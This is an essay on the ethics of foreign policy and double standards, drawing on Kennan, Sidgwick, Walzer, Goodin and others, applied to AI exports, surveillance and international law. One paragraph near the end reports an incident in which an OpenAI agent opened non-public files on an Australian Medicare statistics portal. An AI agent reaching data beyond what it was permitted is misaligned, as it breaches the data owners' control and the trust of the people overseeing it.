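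Kennan also denied that any internationally accepted standards of morality existed. Governments cheerfully sign noble declarations, he said, because the wording is too vague to restrict them. He cited the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki accords. The Western negotiators must have known that the Soviet Union could not carry out some of them, as the West understood the words, without fundamentally changing its system of power. Kennan wondered whether it was moral to press a government into promises one knows it will not keep.

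An exemption for states also requires that moral rules bind only those who accept them, and that governments accept none in common. Both claims are doubtful. A thief who sincerely rejects private property is still a thief. Governments also share some standards, though not very demanding ones. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, describes the rights that nations recognise among themselves as "minimal and largely negative". They mostly protect each nation's integrity and regulate trade and war.

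But Kennan himself argued that without a common code, American policy has to meet America's own standards of justice and propriety, and that Americans should not appeal to those standards when they complain about other governments. On this view, the lack of shared standards limits what one government can accuse another of, but a government still may not do abroad what its own standards condemn.

Carr's suspicion is still often justified, and one way to check it is to see whether a government applies its principle to its friends. Kennan noted that the United States had answered the Soviet action in Afghanistan with sanctions, but had hardly reacted when China did something similar in Tibet. He suspected that principle was not the whole explanation. Such inconsistency is a reason to distrust the government making the accusation, but it doesn't excuse the conduct, and Kennan thought the Soviet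 action reprehensible. Carr didn't stop at suspicion either, and held that political thought needs ideals as well as realism.

Governments would still disagree if they talked about interests instead of morality. *Middle-Ground Ethics* (2011) criticises the habit of opposing morality to reality, "as if moral considerations were not real and interests never illusory". Supporters of the Iraq war, for example, thought that it served a hard national interest, but if Walzer is right about the embargo and the inspections, they were mistaken about the interest as well as the ethics.

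### Rules that others may not keep

Thomas Hobbes gave a better reason, which Sidgwick took more seriously than the rest. Hobbes argued that without a common government, a person who keeps moral rules cannot reasonably expect others to keep them, and merely makes himself "a prey to others". He is therefore obliged to act on the rules only if he has some assurance that others will do the same. States have no authority above them to give this assurance, so on Hobbes's view they are free to break the rules when self-preservation requires it.

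Sidgwick accepted, with careful qualifications, that duties can depend on what others will do. But he thought Hobbes had greatly exaggerated the difference between life under a government and life without one. States regularly make agreements, which they would hardly do if they did not expect each other to keep most of them. Sidgwick also thought the argument was not peculiar to states, since a virtuous person in a lawless society would need the same latitude, and a state with trustworthy neighbours would need much less. On his account, the same morality covers states and persons, and the differences come from their circumstances.

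He allowed states quite limited latitude. Nobody condemns a general for misleading the enemy, or a detective for deceiving criminals. A government that faces a plot may plot in return if it has no other effective defence. It may not make a promise it intends to break, even to a government that has done so, because it can simply disregard that government's promises. If another government habitually evades treaties on strained pretexts, the government dealing with it may claim a similar freedom, but only in urgent need. Otherwise, the other side's bad faith excuses a breach but does not justify it, since every further breach sets a bad precedent and lowers the standard of conduct between nations.

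Sidgwick also considered treaties that a victor imposes by force, which Lauterpacht later wanted to bring into line with private contracts. No thoughtful person would blame a robber's victim for breaking a promise made under threat of death, but Sidgwick thought the same rule would be dangerous for states. A victor who could not rely on the loser's promises would have a motive to crush the loser completely. But if such treaties lasted for ever, aggressors would have more to gain from a well-timed attack. He settled for a compromise he admitted was vague, in which the treaty binds the loser for a time and gradually loses its force as circumstances change. Here the absence of a common government does change a moral rule, though partly to protect the defeated.

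The permission Sidgwick grants depends on the past conduct of the particular state one is dealing with. A government that has suffered from one neighbour's bad faith is not thereby permitted to cheat another. Since the permission is for self-protection, it also does not justify mistreating the faithless government's citizens, who have broken no treaty.

Its weak point is that each government decides for itself whether its neighbour is treacherous and whether its own need is urgent. Sidgwick knew how badly such judgements can go, and cited Adam Smith's remark that conscience often needs the presence of a real spectator to wake it. A government's nearest spectators are its own citizens, who may profit from the wrong it does, while impartial spectators are usually far away.

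### Why groups behave worse than their members

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups are less able than individuals to restrain their impulses or to understand what other people need. Patriotism can make this worse, so that a nation of generous people may behave more greedily than any of them would alone. A soldier who dies for his country acts unselfishly, but his country may use the sacrifice for selfish ends. His fellow citizens can support those ends with a clear conscience because they feel they are serving something larger than themselves.

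Niebuhr's account explains much of what Sidgwick and Kennan complained about, but it justifies none of it. A crowd may loot a shop that hardly any of its members would have robbed alone. The police have to plan for this, but nobody concludes that crowds are entitled to loot. Some writers listed the successful crimes of great statesmen, and Sidgwick replied that such a list cannot show the crimes were right unless one already assumes that whatever successful states do is right.

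If anything, Niebuhr's account supports more outside checks on governments. A group that is bad at noticing its own selfishness will also be a poor judge of when it deserves an exemption. Niebuhr did not expect appeals to conscience to be enough to restrain a powerful group, and thought it would take opposing power.

### Aggression as a crime

Supporters of the morality of states start from rights. Walzer gave the best-known modern account in *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he calls the conventional view of aggression the "legalist paradigm". Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, lists its six propositions, which come to this:

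1. Independent states form an international society.
2. This society has a law that gives its members rights, above all to their territory and their political sovereignty.
3. Any use of force, or imminent threat of force, against those rights is aggression, and aggression is a crime.
4. The victim may fight in self-defence, and the victim and any other state may fight to enforce the law.
5. Nothing but aggression can justify war.
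6. Once other states have driven the aggressor back, they may also punish it.

This version of the domestic analogy gives states the rights and duties of persons, but there are no police. An invasion corresponds to armed robbery or murder, and other states may enforce the rules themselves. The paradigm also rules out much of what reason of state allows. Even if a government could prove that a war would make its people safer and richer, the war would still be a crime if the other country had neither attacked anyone nor threatened to.

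Walzer noticed that the likeness between states and persons is imperfect. Domestic law distinguishes assault from armed robbery and recognises several degrees of murder, while international law calls every violation of a state's territory or independence "aggression". In his 2007 article *The Crime of Aggressive War*, Walzer recalls his explanation that aggression is wrong because it forces people to fight and die for the state that protects their common life. The wrong is therefore done to people, even though the law describes it as an offence against a state.

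Walzer also revised the paradigm. He permits a strike against an attack that is certain and about to happen, but not a preventive war against a threat that may never materialise. He allows some interventions, mainly to help a nation fighting to leave a larger state, to balance another power's intervention in a civil war, or to stop a massacre.

In its classic form, the theory concerns what a government has done, not what kind of government it is. Courts similarly convict people for their acts rather than their characters. Walzer points out that the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War followed the theory strictly. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and then stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power.

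### Whether a state's independence has worth of its own

Most people think that a person has a right to life and liberty simply by being a person. It is less obvious why a state should have such rights. Walzer, in his chapter on aggression, *Law and Order in International Society*, derives them from the consent of the governed, but a large share of the world's governments have never asked for consent.

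Charles Beitz and David Luban both objected to treating states like persons. Someone who forces an adult to change his religion overrides that person's will. When foreign troops remove a dictator, it is harder to say whose will they have overridden, apart from the dictator's. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that a state lacks the single consciousness and rational will of a person. So its claim to be left alone has to rest on something else, such as the justice of its institutions.

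Luban (1980), in *Just War and Human Rights*, distinguishes two agreements that are both called a "social contract": a "horizontal" contract, in which people form a community with one another, and a "vertical" contract, in which they accept a state as their ruler. People who live under a tyranny may have made only the horizontal one. They are still a nation, so no foreign power may annex them, but their state has no right against intervention. Luban writes that states are "not to be loved, and seldom to be trusted" because they consist mostly of people who enjoy power. He prefers to speak of crimes against citizens, while his opponents speak of crimes against states.

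Luban's own test for a just war depends on what he calls socially basic human rights. Mueller explains that these are the rights a person needs in order to enjoy any others, including the right not to be killed or tortured and the right to adequate food, clean water and shelter. Under this test, a war to defend these rights is just if its harm is not out of proportion to the good it does. A starving country could even justly invade a neighbour to secure food that an embargo was keeping from it, although Luban limited this to catastrophes that endanger life.

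### Walzer's reply

Walzer conceded that a tyrant has no moral claim on his subjects' obedience and that they may rebel. He said the political community underneath the state is what matters, and the government is only its instrument. But he denied that the right to rebel passes to foreigners. People may put off a rebellion because they are cautious, used to the government, or loyal to its leaders. A foreign army, even a well-meaning one, overrides those judgements with its own.

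Foreigners must therefore presume that a government "fits" its people, even if it is not democratic. They may drop the presumption only when the lack of fit is radically apparent, as when the government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people. So a state can be illegitimate at home, where its subjects may overthrow it, and still have a right not to be invaded.

Luban's main example was Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost to Anastasio Somoza's government in August and September of 1978 and defeated it in the summer of 1979. Luban thought the revolt was clear evidence that the state lacked consent, and Walzer understood him to favour a foreign rescue of the rebels in 1978. Walzer replied that between the two campaigns the rebels negotiated with other groups to broaden their support, and had to make fairly explicit commitments about the government they would set up.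 If a foreign army had won the war for them in 1978, he argued, the outsiders and their favourite faction would have decided those matters.

This reply is persuasive because it identifies something that Nicaraguans would have lost. But it depends on how events turned out. If Somoza had destroyed the rebels in 1978, there would have been no negotiations for a foreign army to interrupt.

Mueller finds two separate arguments in Walzer. One is that foreigners know too little about a community to judge whether its government suits it. The other is that a community has a right to determine its own affairs. The argument from ignorance fails whenever foreigners know enough, so Walzer's case depends heavily on self-determination. To isolate this second argument, Walzer imagines a repressive religious dictatorship in Algeria with deep roots in the country's history and culture. Sweden has a chemical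 that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if added to their water supply. Nobody would die, and the Algerians would feel no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it.

Most readers will agree, but perhaps for a different reason. The chemical changes people's minds without their permission, which would be wrong even if the victims had no history or culture in common, and even if the Algerian government did it. The example would be a better test if Sweden could remove the dictators without changing anybody's beliefs. In that case, it is much less clear that Algerians would have a complaint.

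Luban answered Walzer later in 1980 with *The Romance of the Nation State*, which argues that the unified nation-state is a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. The apparent fit between people and government may only be fear. Walzer's partial answer was that soldiers and police officers come from families and villages and will not fight for long unless the government has some support in society. That is probably true, but the support may come from one region or ethnic group while the rest of the country lives in terror.

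Walzer and his critics agree that a state's independence has no worth apart from its people, but they disagree about whether people with a bad government still lose something when foreigners replace it. *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (Beitz, 2011) emphasises how far Walzer's view is from the traditional picture of a society of states. For Walzer, a state protects the place where people can win their rights and make them effective: "as individuals need a home, so rights require a location". This is a strong argument for leaving most authoritarian countries to their own citizens, but it is much weaker where a government and its subjects share no common life.

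Walzer later came close to saying so. In 2007 he said that all members of the United Nations have the same legal value but not the same moral value. He did not count the 2003 invasion of Iraq as aggression in the moral sense, because he thought there had been no common life in Iraq under Saddam Hussein and most Iraqis had not been prepared to defend the regime. He still thought the invasion was wrong, because the Americans had imposed the risks of war on Iraqis when no massacre was under way. He placed it between the German attack on Poland, which was plainly aggression, and NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which he considered just.

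Walzer mainly defends a state's right against foreign armies. He does not rule out every use of diplomatic or economic pressure, though he admits that the line is hard to draw. The state holds this right for its people's sake, so a dictator who waives it by inviting in foreign police does not waive his opponents' own complaints about what the police do to them.

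## When a difference between home and abroad is a double standard

A country doesn't wrong foreigners by denying them its old-age pension, but most people would object if it let its companies sell them medicine that it bans at home as poisonous. Both policies treat people at home better than people abroad. To judge whether such a difference is fair, we need to know why the rule exists at home.

### The test

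The argument that a difference between home and abroad is a double standard has four steps:

1. A rule binds people at home for some reason, R.
2. R applies equally to the same conduct abroad.
3. No other reason, applying only abroad, justifies a difference.
4. So exempting the conduct abroad is a double standard.

A country might ban heaters that leak carbon monoxide because the gas kills people who breathe it. The gas also kills people abroad, so a manufacturer who exports the heaters can't defend himself by saying that the law stops at the border. That only repeats the difference he has to justify. He would have a better defence if his foreign buyers used the heaters only outdoors, where the gas disperses, because the reason for the ban would then hardly apply.

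A government can't escape the accusation just by describing its reason narrowly. Suppose it says the ban exists "to protect our own residents", a reason that by definition doesn't apply to anyone else. Residents presumably need protection from the gas because it would kill them, and that is true of everyone. The narrow description adds only that the government cares more about its own residents. That may be a good reason for a difference, but the government has to defend it under step 3.

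Rules often have more than one reason behind them. One legislator may vote for safety tests to prevent injuries, and another to create work for the local testing industry. Anyone checking for a double standard then has to consider each reason separately, and may reach different answers.

Even a successful accusation of a double standard shows only that a government is inconsistent. The government could become consistent by repealing the rule at home, which would help nobody abroad. If the reason for the rule was bad, as with a law against books that insult the president, extending the rule to foreigners would make matters worse.

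### Partiality and hypocrisy

Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relationship to them. A government that builds hospitals at home before it pays for any abroad is partial, but most people wouldn't call that a double standard, because they think the government's relationship to its citizens justifies it. Partiality is therefore usually part of the defence against a charge of double standards, and the dispute is about how much it can excuse.

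Hypocrisy means professing a rule one does not follow. A government that says its safety laws are for its own people, and that foreigners can look after themselves, may have a double standard without being hypocritical. A government that denounces mass surveillance while secretly reading everyone's messages, at home and abroad, is hypocritical but treats everyone alike. *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, an essay on the sanctions that democracies impose in democracy's name, calls charges of hypocrisy "almost as elusive as they are ubiquitous". They are elusive partly because a hypocrite may be right, like a smoker who warns others against smoking. A double standard is easier to establish because it doesn't require proof that the government is insincere.

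A government accused of a double standard can sometimes point to a real difference between the cases. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, describes Jeane Kirkpatrick's 1979 essay "Dictatorships and Double Standards" as perhaps the best-known attempt to justify hypocrisy in American foreign policy. But Kirkpatrick also argued for treating friendly autocracies more gently than communist governments because the autocracies were more likely to become democracies. If she was right, the two cases differed in a way that mattered. Her prediction looked much weaker after 1989, when communist governments across Eastern Europe gave way to elected ones.

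### Sorting rules by their reasons

Rules against injuring people apply most widely. A poisonous dye does the same damage in any country, so the reason for banning it holds wherever somebody might use it. Local conditions can change the risk, but they don't always justify looser rules. An untested medical model, for example, is more dangerous in a country with few doctors to catch its mistakes.

Other rules limit a government's power over the people it rules. Police need a warrant to search a house partly because the government they work for can also arrest the householder, take her property and silence her party before an election. A foreign government usually can't do these things to her, so this part of the reason doesn't apply to it. But she still has an interest in keeping her letters private, whoever opens them, and she can't vote against a minister in another country who orders them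 opened.

Taxes, jury service and compulsory schooling sustain institutions that people share. A foreigner who never uses a country's courts or schools has no complaint if its government leaves him out of both the burdens and the benefits.

Some rules are reciprocal, meaning that each side keeps them because the other does. Two countries that recognise each other's driving licences don't have to recognise those of a country that rejects theirs. Governments can abuse this reasoning by calling a duty reciprocal to get out of it. A ban on torture, for example, protects prisoners, who have usually made no reciprocal bargain, so their own government's use of torture doesn't justify torturing them.

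A community may also use a rule to set how much risk it will accept. Countries differ over fireworks, raw-milk cheese and nuclear power, and none of them need be mistaken, because people can reasonably balance safety against pleasure or cheap electricity in different ways. One country's limit is then no reason for another to adopt the same one, provided that the people who choose the risk also bear it.

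Safety testing for frontier AI combines two of these reasons. The tests are meant to prevent injury, but the pass mark reflects a choice about acceptable risk. Another country could reasonably accept a higher failure rate, but its people seem to have less reason to prefer that nobody measure it.

### Special duties to one's own people

The most common defence of unequal treatment is that people owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. Kennan's argument that a government is the agent of its society is one version of this. In *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the philosopher Goodin (1988) checked the idea against the law, using international law as a rough guide to what a state may do to foreigners and domestic public law as a guide to what it may do to its citizens. He found that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens.

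Under the rules Goodin collected, a government may allow factory fumes to harm its own citizens, but not its neighbours across the frontier. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, even if this disadvantages citizens downstream, but it may not disadvantage foreigners by damming an international river. The American Price-Anderson Act limited the liability of civilian nuclear operators to $560 million. Goodin argued that if the Fermi reactor near Detroit had partly melted down and polluted Canada, that limit would not have been valid under international law for damage to Canadians.

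States do have stronger duties to help their citizens, for instance by protecting them when they travel. But the special tie between a state and its citizens doesn't make every duty stronger. In these examples, states have to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming citizens.

One explanation is that a country is a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens because they share in the gains. Goodin rejects this because such a society would have to give full membership to every guest worker who contributes more than he costs. It would also have to exclude citizens born with disabilities severe enough that they will always cost more than they contribute. Countries often exclude the guest workers and keep the disabled citizens, and Goodin thinks they are right to keep the disabled citizens.

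Goodin's own explanation starts with a drowning swimmer. Everyone on the beach has a duty to save her, but a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way, so somebody appoints a lifeguard. Similarly, each state looks after its own citizens because this is an efficient way to carry out duties everyone has to everyone. If a person has no competent protector, the responsibility returns to everyone else, just as all the doctors in a hospital are responsible for a patient left off every doctor's list by mistake. Many people lack a competent protector, so Goodin concludes that in the present world it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

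Goodin's evidence is open to question because governments shaped the customs he relies on. They may have agreed to stop fumes from crossing borders because a neighbouring government can retaliate, while a citizen harmed by fumes at home can't. Goodin concedes that law matches morality only roughly. Many people would also reject the lifeguard comparison because they think they owe something to compatriots simply as compatriots, just as someone helps his sister without asking whether that is the most efficient way to distribute help.

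Even on their view, special duties have the same limit as Kennan's agency argument. They explain why a government spends more on its own people, but do little to explain why it would let a company sell abroad something too dangerous to sell at home.

### Shared coercion

Some philosophers look instead at what a state does to the people inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, the modern debate goes back largely to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which John Rawls argued that some economic inequalities are unjust. Later writers asked whether inequality between countries is unjust for the same reasons.

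*Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake 2001) argues that one can care impartially about all human beings and still apply some principles only within a state. A state forces its residents to pay taxes and respect the property rights it defines. This threatens their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives, so the state owes each of them a justification for this coercion. The poorest residents can fairly ask why the rules leave them with so much less than others. On this view, the concern with how much people have relative to each other applies to those who live under the same coercive system. A foreigner can still object to being poor, but can't object in the same way to being poorer than the state's residents.

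Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He added that a state claims to act in its members' name, so they in some sense make its laws as well as live under them. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a reply to Nagel, summarizes his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state, so without a global state there can be no global justice. Nagel was using "justice" mainly for social and economic equality, so his thesis doesn't permit a state to do anything it likes abroad. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, explains that views of this type reserve economic and social rights for people within a state but extend human rights to everyone. Nagel thought the basic rights against violence and enslavement did not depend on a shared government.

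Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, shares Blake's commitment to autonomy but holds that egalitarian principles apply globally. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, raises another objection, pointing out that border controls also subject foreigners to force and threats of punishment. He argues that these controls are democratically legitimate only if foreigners, too, have a right to take part in deciding them. David Miller disputes his account of both coercion and legitimacy. But if Abizadeh is even partly right, a state coerces some people who aren't its citizens, so a defence based on coercion can't simply exclude everyone abroad.

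The defence also covers less of the AI debate than it seems to. It gives a government a reason to pay for AI training courses at home without paying for equal ones abroad, and perhaps to spend tax revenue from its AI companies on its own citizens. But neither Blake nor Nagel gives those companies a reason to expose foreigners to dangers from which the law protects people at home.

### Respect for another people's choices

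Lowry (2008) notes in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* that Nagel treated Rawls as a prime example of Nagel's own approach. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls thought a liberal country should tolerate countries that are not liberal if they are what he called "decent". A decent people is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults its main social groups before making decisions, though it may have an official religion and unequal voting rights. Tolerating such a people means accepting it as an equal and not using sanctions to make it change.

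The most promising reason to let rules differ is that another people has considered a risk and accepted it. Outsiders who then insist on their own limit treat that people's members like children. Rawls also described "burdened societies", which lack the resources or know-how to run decent institutions, and said that better-placed peoples should help them. A government that wants safety tests but can't find engineers to run them is in a somewhat similar position. It hasn't chosen to go without tests, so respect for its choices doesn't justify selling it an untested product.

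The problem is that Rawls treats a people as a unit. A religious minority in a decent society may have been heard and overruled without ever having an equal vote, so outsiders who respect "the people's choice" are respecting a decision that others made for that minority. Rawls replied that contempt from abroad breeds resentment and makes reform from within less likely. That is a fair point about sanctions, but it is less persuasive about a dangerous export, because a company that keeps its product at home isn't trying to reform anyone.

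### Who consents

If a health ministry licenses an untested model and a hospital buys it, the minister and the hospital manager have both agreed to its use, but the patients may not know about it. The ministry's agreement can count as the patients' own only if the ministry has some authority to speak for them. A parliament that voters can punish for a failed model has a better claim to that authority than a military government does, and a minister who takes money from the seller has hardly any claim to it.

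The people who agree also have to know what they are accepting. A licence means little if the seller did not mention that nobody had tested the model. And a country can accept risks only for itself. Its permission does not cover the risk that a faulty model can bring down banks in a neighbouring country, just as it would not cover fumes drifting across the border.

Walzer used the presumption that a government fits its people to argue against invasion, but refusing to sell doesn't override anyone's decisions the way an invasion does. An importing government's permission removes an objection to the sale but doesn't give that government a right to the goods, so an exporting government can forbid the sale and still respect the permission.

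However, a ban may harm the importing country. Where doctors are scarce, even an unreliable medical model might save lives, and people there have more to lose from a delay than people in a rich country. This reason applies only abroad, but it supports quicker testing, or a supervised trial that patients know about, better than it supports a sale with no conditions.

### The two-country example

A company in country A wants to sell an untested model to country B and train its next model there. A's intelligence service wants to search the private messages of B's citizens. Country A has a testing rule and a ban on mass surveillance, but country B has neither.

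A's testing rule exists to prevent injuries, and that reason applies in B at least as strongly. If B has no agency to notice failures early, the damage may spread further there. A's special duties to its own people do not permit it to injure others, so they do not justify the exemption. The argument from shared coercion does not justify it either, because that argument is about how economic goods are distributed.

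The remaining consideration is B's own choice. The sale is probably not a double standard if B's parliament debated and rejected a testing rule, B knows that nobody has tested this model, and a failure would affect only B. It is a double standard if B wants tests but has no one to run them. Goodin's account supports the same conclusion, because B's people have no competent protector in this matter and A can't leave their protection to a government that is unable to provide it. If the model will run payments that pass through a third country, even B's fully informed consent isn't enough to justify the sale.

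The company may also argue that a foreign rival will sell B an untested model anyway. This is a real difference from the situation at home, because A's law stops every seller there but stops only A's companies in B. The argument still depends on whether the rival exists and its model is as dangerous. Even then, it mainly shows that a ban would protect few people. If the company made the sale, it would still be the one causing the injury. A could avoid much of the problem by having the model tested before export and giving B the results, so that B could set its own pass mark.

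Training the next model in B is a different case, because A's rule applies to release, not training. The company would not need to test at this stage at home either, so the move does not exempt it from anything. It may be moving for cheaper electricity. It will need the tests when it releases the finished model in A, and releasing the model in B would be the same case as the sale.

The answer would change if A regulated training as well. Suppose A made developers guard a model's parameters against theft. A thief could use the model to injure people anywhere, so B could not waive the rule on everybody's behalf. B could waive a limit on noise from the cooling fans, because that limit protects the people next door, and those in B might accept more noise in return for jobs.

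The spying is partly a double standard. One reason A bans it at home is that a government that can read everyone's messages can use them to jail its critics and stay in office. This reason is much weaker in B, where A's government has no police and the citizens don't vote in its elections. But the ban also protects privacy, and B's citizens have as much interest in that as A's do. A may argue that it has to rely on secret methods in B because it can't send police there to investigate a plot. This could justify looser procedures for watching particular suspects, but not searching the messages of people nobody suspects, so leaving B's citizens entirely outside the ban's protection fails the test.

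An invitation from B's government would not fix this and might make it worse. If A's service passes names to B's police, the people it has read about can end up in prison, so the reason that seemed weak abroad applies in full.

### What hypocrisy costs

Breaking a rule may hurt a government that has preached it to others, though scholars disagree about how much. Stephen Krasner argued in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that rulers have long professed the principle of non-intervention and violated it when it suited them. No authority above states can force them to choose between the principle and the violations, so both have persisted. In *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, Millar (2024) reports that her field typically treats hypocrisy as functional and even valuable, a view she challenges.

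Martha Finnemore, who also writes on international norms, argued in a 2009 article that a dominant power has more to lose from unrestrained hypocrisy because it needs other countries to see it as legitimate. She thought some hypocrisy was unavoidable and could even help. She and Henry Farrell later claimed that leaks about American spying did the most damage by making it harder for Washington to break its own principles without consequences. If so, the damage from hypocrisy depends partly on who finds out. In *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, Drezner lists cases of American hypocrisy, such as praising free enterprise while restricting imports of sugar and steel, but asks whether it is worse than what the other great powers offer.

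Foreign governments do complain about double standards. The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, quotes Maneesh Gobin, then foreign minister of Mauritius, who said in June 2024 that his country had voted for United Nations resolutions against the aggression in Ukraine, but that when it came to Mauritius's own claim to the Chagos Archipelago, "the same standards do not apply and no one cares". The German broadcaster DW reports that the conference's survey of nine populous countries in the Global South found a widespread belief that Western countries fall short of their own standards, though many respondents still valued established international rules. The survey shows that people hold this belief, but not how much support any country loses because of it.

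Experiments can come closer to measuring how much a double standard harms the country that holds it. A report advising the US military (NSI 2021) drew on experiments in Taiwan and southeastern Europe and found that hypocrisy by any of the competing great powers led people to view that power negatively. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist, ran two survey experiments on Chinese reactions to news of racial discrimination in the United States. The news gave the Chinese government substantial propaganda benefits, but he argues that it may also draw attention to human rights in a country that normally censors the subject.

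Two other projects are less directly relevant. Turnbull-Dugarte, Grahn and colleagues (2025) used data on 32,080 people in 35 countries and found that attacks on women's rights in the United States damaged its standing abroad, but people may dislike such attacks without thinking about hypocrisy. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, ran large experiments on accusations of breaking international law in India, South Africa and two other countries. The accusations persuaded some people and provoked a backlash among others, depending on what they already believed and whether they trusted the source.

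To test directly whether a double standard affects foreign support, researchers could tell two groups of foreigners about the same act and tell only one group that the country responsible forbids it at home. There is no well-established estimate from such a test, and certainly none for AI exports or surveillance.

The clearest figures concern a government's support among its own citizens. In August and September 2021, researchers gave 2,452 American adults invented stories set in 2027, in which Russia, Turkey or Germany mistreated refugees or secretly funded a candidate in a French election. In each story, the United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. Some participants then read that the accused government had declined to comment. Others read that it had pointed to similar, recent American conduct, which fact-checkers had confirmed. Among those who read about the American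 conduct, approval of the American response was 18 percentage points lower and support for sanctions was 10 points lower. The accusation reduced support about as much when it came from Germany as when it came from Russia.

Older American misconduct of the same type lowered approval by 13 points. An unrelated charge, that the United States had tortured terrorism suspects, lowered it by 7 points and had no significant effect on support for sanctions. So people seem to care whether the two cases are alike, which is also what the test for a double standard requires. But real accusations rarely come with confirmation from fact-checkers, and the effect may be smaller when people can dismiss the charge as false.

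In January 2022, the researchers ran a follow-up with 3,200 American adults to test whether the United States could limit the damage by replying to the criticism. In the election story, no reply significantly changed approval, including the claim that America interfered only to protect democracy. In the refugee story, the damage shrank by 11 points when the government said it had looked into the complaints and improved conditions.

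## What international law allows and requires across a border

A government can have a double standard without breaking international law. That law consists mainly of treaties and custom, which is what states regularly do because they believe the law requires it. Neither is meant to make governments consistent. If country A requires testing at home but lets its company sell an untested model to country B, people in B may have a good moral complaint but no legal case.

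Lawyers would ask whether country A may regulate what its company does in country B, whether it must, and whether a principle that most countries follow at home has become law between countries. A yes to one doesn't settle the others. Country A may be free to forbid the sale but have no duty to do so, and the fact that every country punishes burglary is little evidence of what states owe one another.

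An incident in June 2026 raises all of these issues. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. Most of the relevant law comes from much older disputes about ships and air pollution.

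### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

Territory is the most secure ground for jurisdiction. It covers acts that begin in one country and end in another, so if a man shoots across a border and kills someone on the other side, both countries may prosecute him. Territorial jurisdiction also lets a government set conditions for selling in its market, which is largely how the European Union's AI Act reaches foreign companies. Nationality is nearly as secure. A country may make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they go, and many use this power to punish their businesspeople for bribing foreign officials.

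Governments disagree more about whether a country may regulate conduct abroad because of its effects at home. The attraction of doing so is that a cartel formed in one country can raise prices in another. In 1945 an American appeals court held that American law could apply to foreign aluminium producers who had agreed abroad to restrict their output, if they intended to affect imports into the United States and succeeded. Foreign governments resented such rulings for decades, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that let ministers forbid companies to comply with them. The European Union's courts have since accepted a version of the same principle.

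The leading case on how much freedom states have arose from a collision on the high seas in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could try him only if a rule of international law permitted it, and Turkey replied that it could do so as long as no rule forbade it.

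The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey in 1927. It held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be "presumed". It found no rule against the trial, partly because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship.

The judges in *Lotus* split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. States later agreed by treaty that after a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute. Governments that regulate conduct abroad nearly always cite some connection to it, so they don't seem to believe that *Lotus* lets them regulate without one.

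Hardly anyone disputes the judgment's rule on enforcement. A state may make rules about conduct abroad and punish offenders who come within its jurisdiction, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So state A can order its company to keep records of a training run in state B and fine the company at its headquarters if the records are missing, but A's inspectors can't enter the data centre in B unless B agrees.

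The American chip rule of November 2026 is close to the limit of what a state may regulate abroad, because it binds some foreign data centre operators whose only connection with the United States is their chips. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that relied on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States withdrew the measures within months. Buyers have weaker grounds to object to conditions they accepted at purchase than to new duties imposed on chips they already own.

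One objection to extraterritorial rules, which govern conduct outside a state's territory, is that they are undemocratic. If country A regulates AI development in country B, it imposes its people's choices on B's people, who can't vote A's legislators out. If B's parliament has debated and rejected safety tests, then by requiring them A overrides a decision made by people it doesn't represent.

A can reply that it may bind its own companies, which enjoy the protection of its law, and that B can still make its own rules for everybody else. If A forbids the export of untested models, B's hospitals can buy them from another country or build their own. This is a good argument for controlling A's exports, but a weaker one for controlling a subsidiary registered in B, which the law generally treats as B's company even if A's citizens own every share.

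The worst conflicts arise when A orders something that B forbids, such as handing over records that B's privacy law protects. A can avoid many of these conflicts by regulating the part of the business that happens in A. For example, it can block the model's export without regulating how the hospital in B operates.

### When a state must act

A state has a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. It can fulfil this duty even if it fails to prevent such harm. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the idea to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and about the protection of foreigners and their property.

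One of those disputes concerned the *Alabama*, a ship that a private firm near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. It destroyed dozens of Union merchant vessels. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had not used due diligence to stop the ship, and Britain paid 15.5 million dollars for the damage done by it and other ships. Britain had argued that its laws gave ministers too little power over shipbuilders. The arbitrators rejected this argument, which would have let any government escape its duties abroad by keeping its laws weak at home. But Britain had agreed in advance to the standard they applied, so the award is only partial evidence of what states owe one another without such an agreement.

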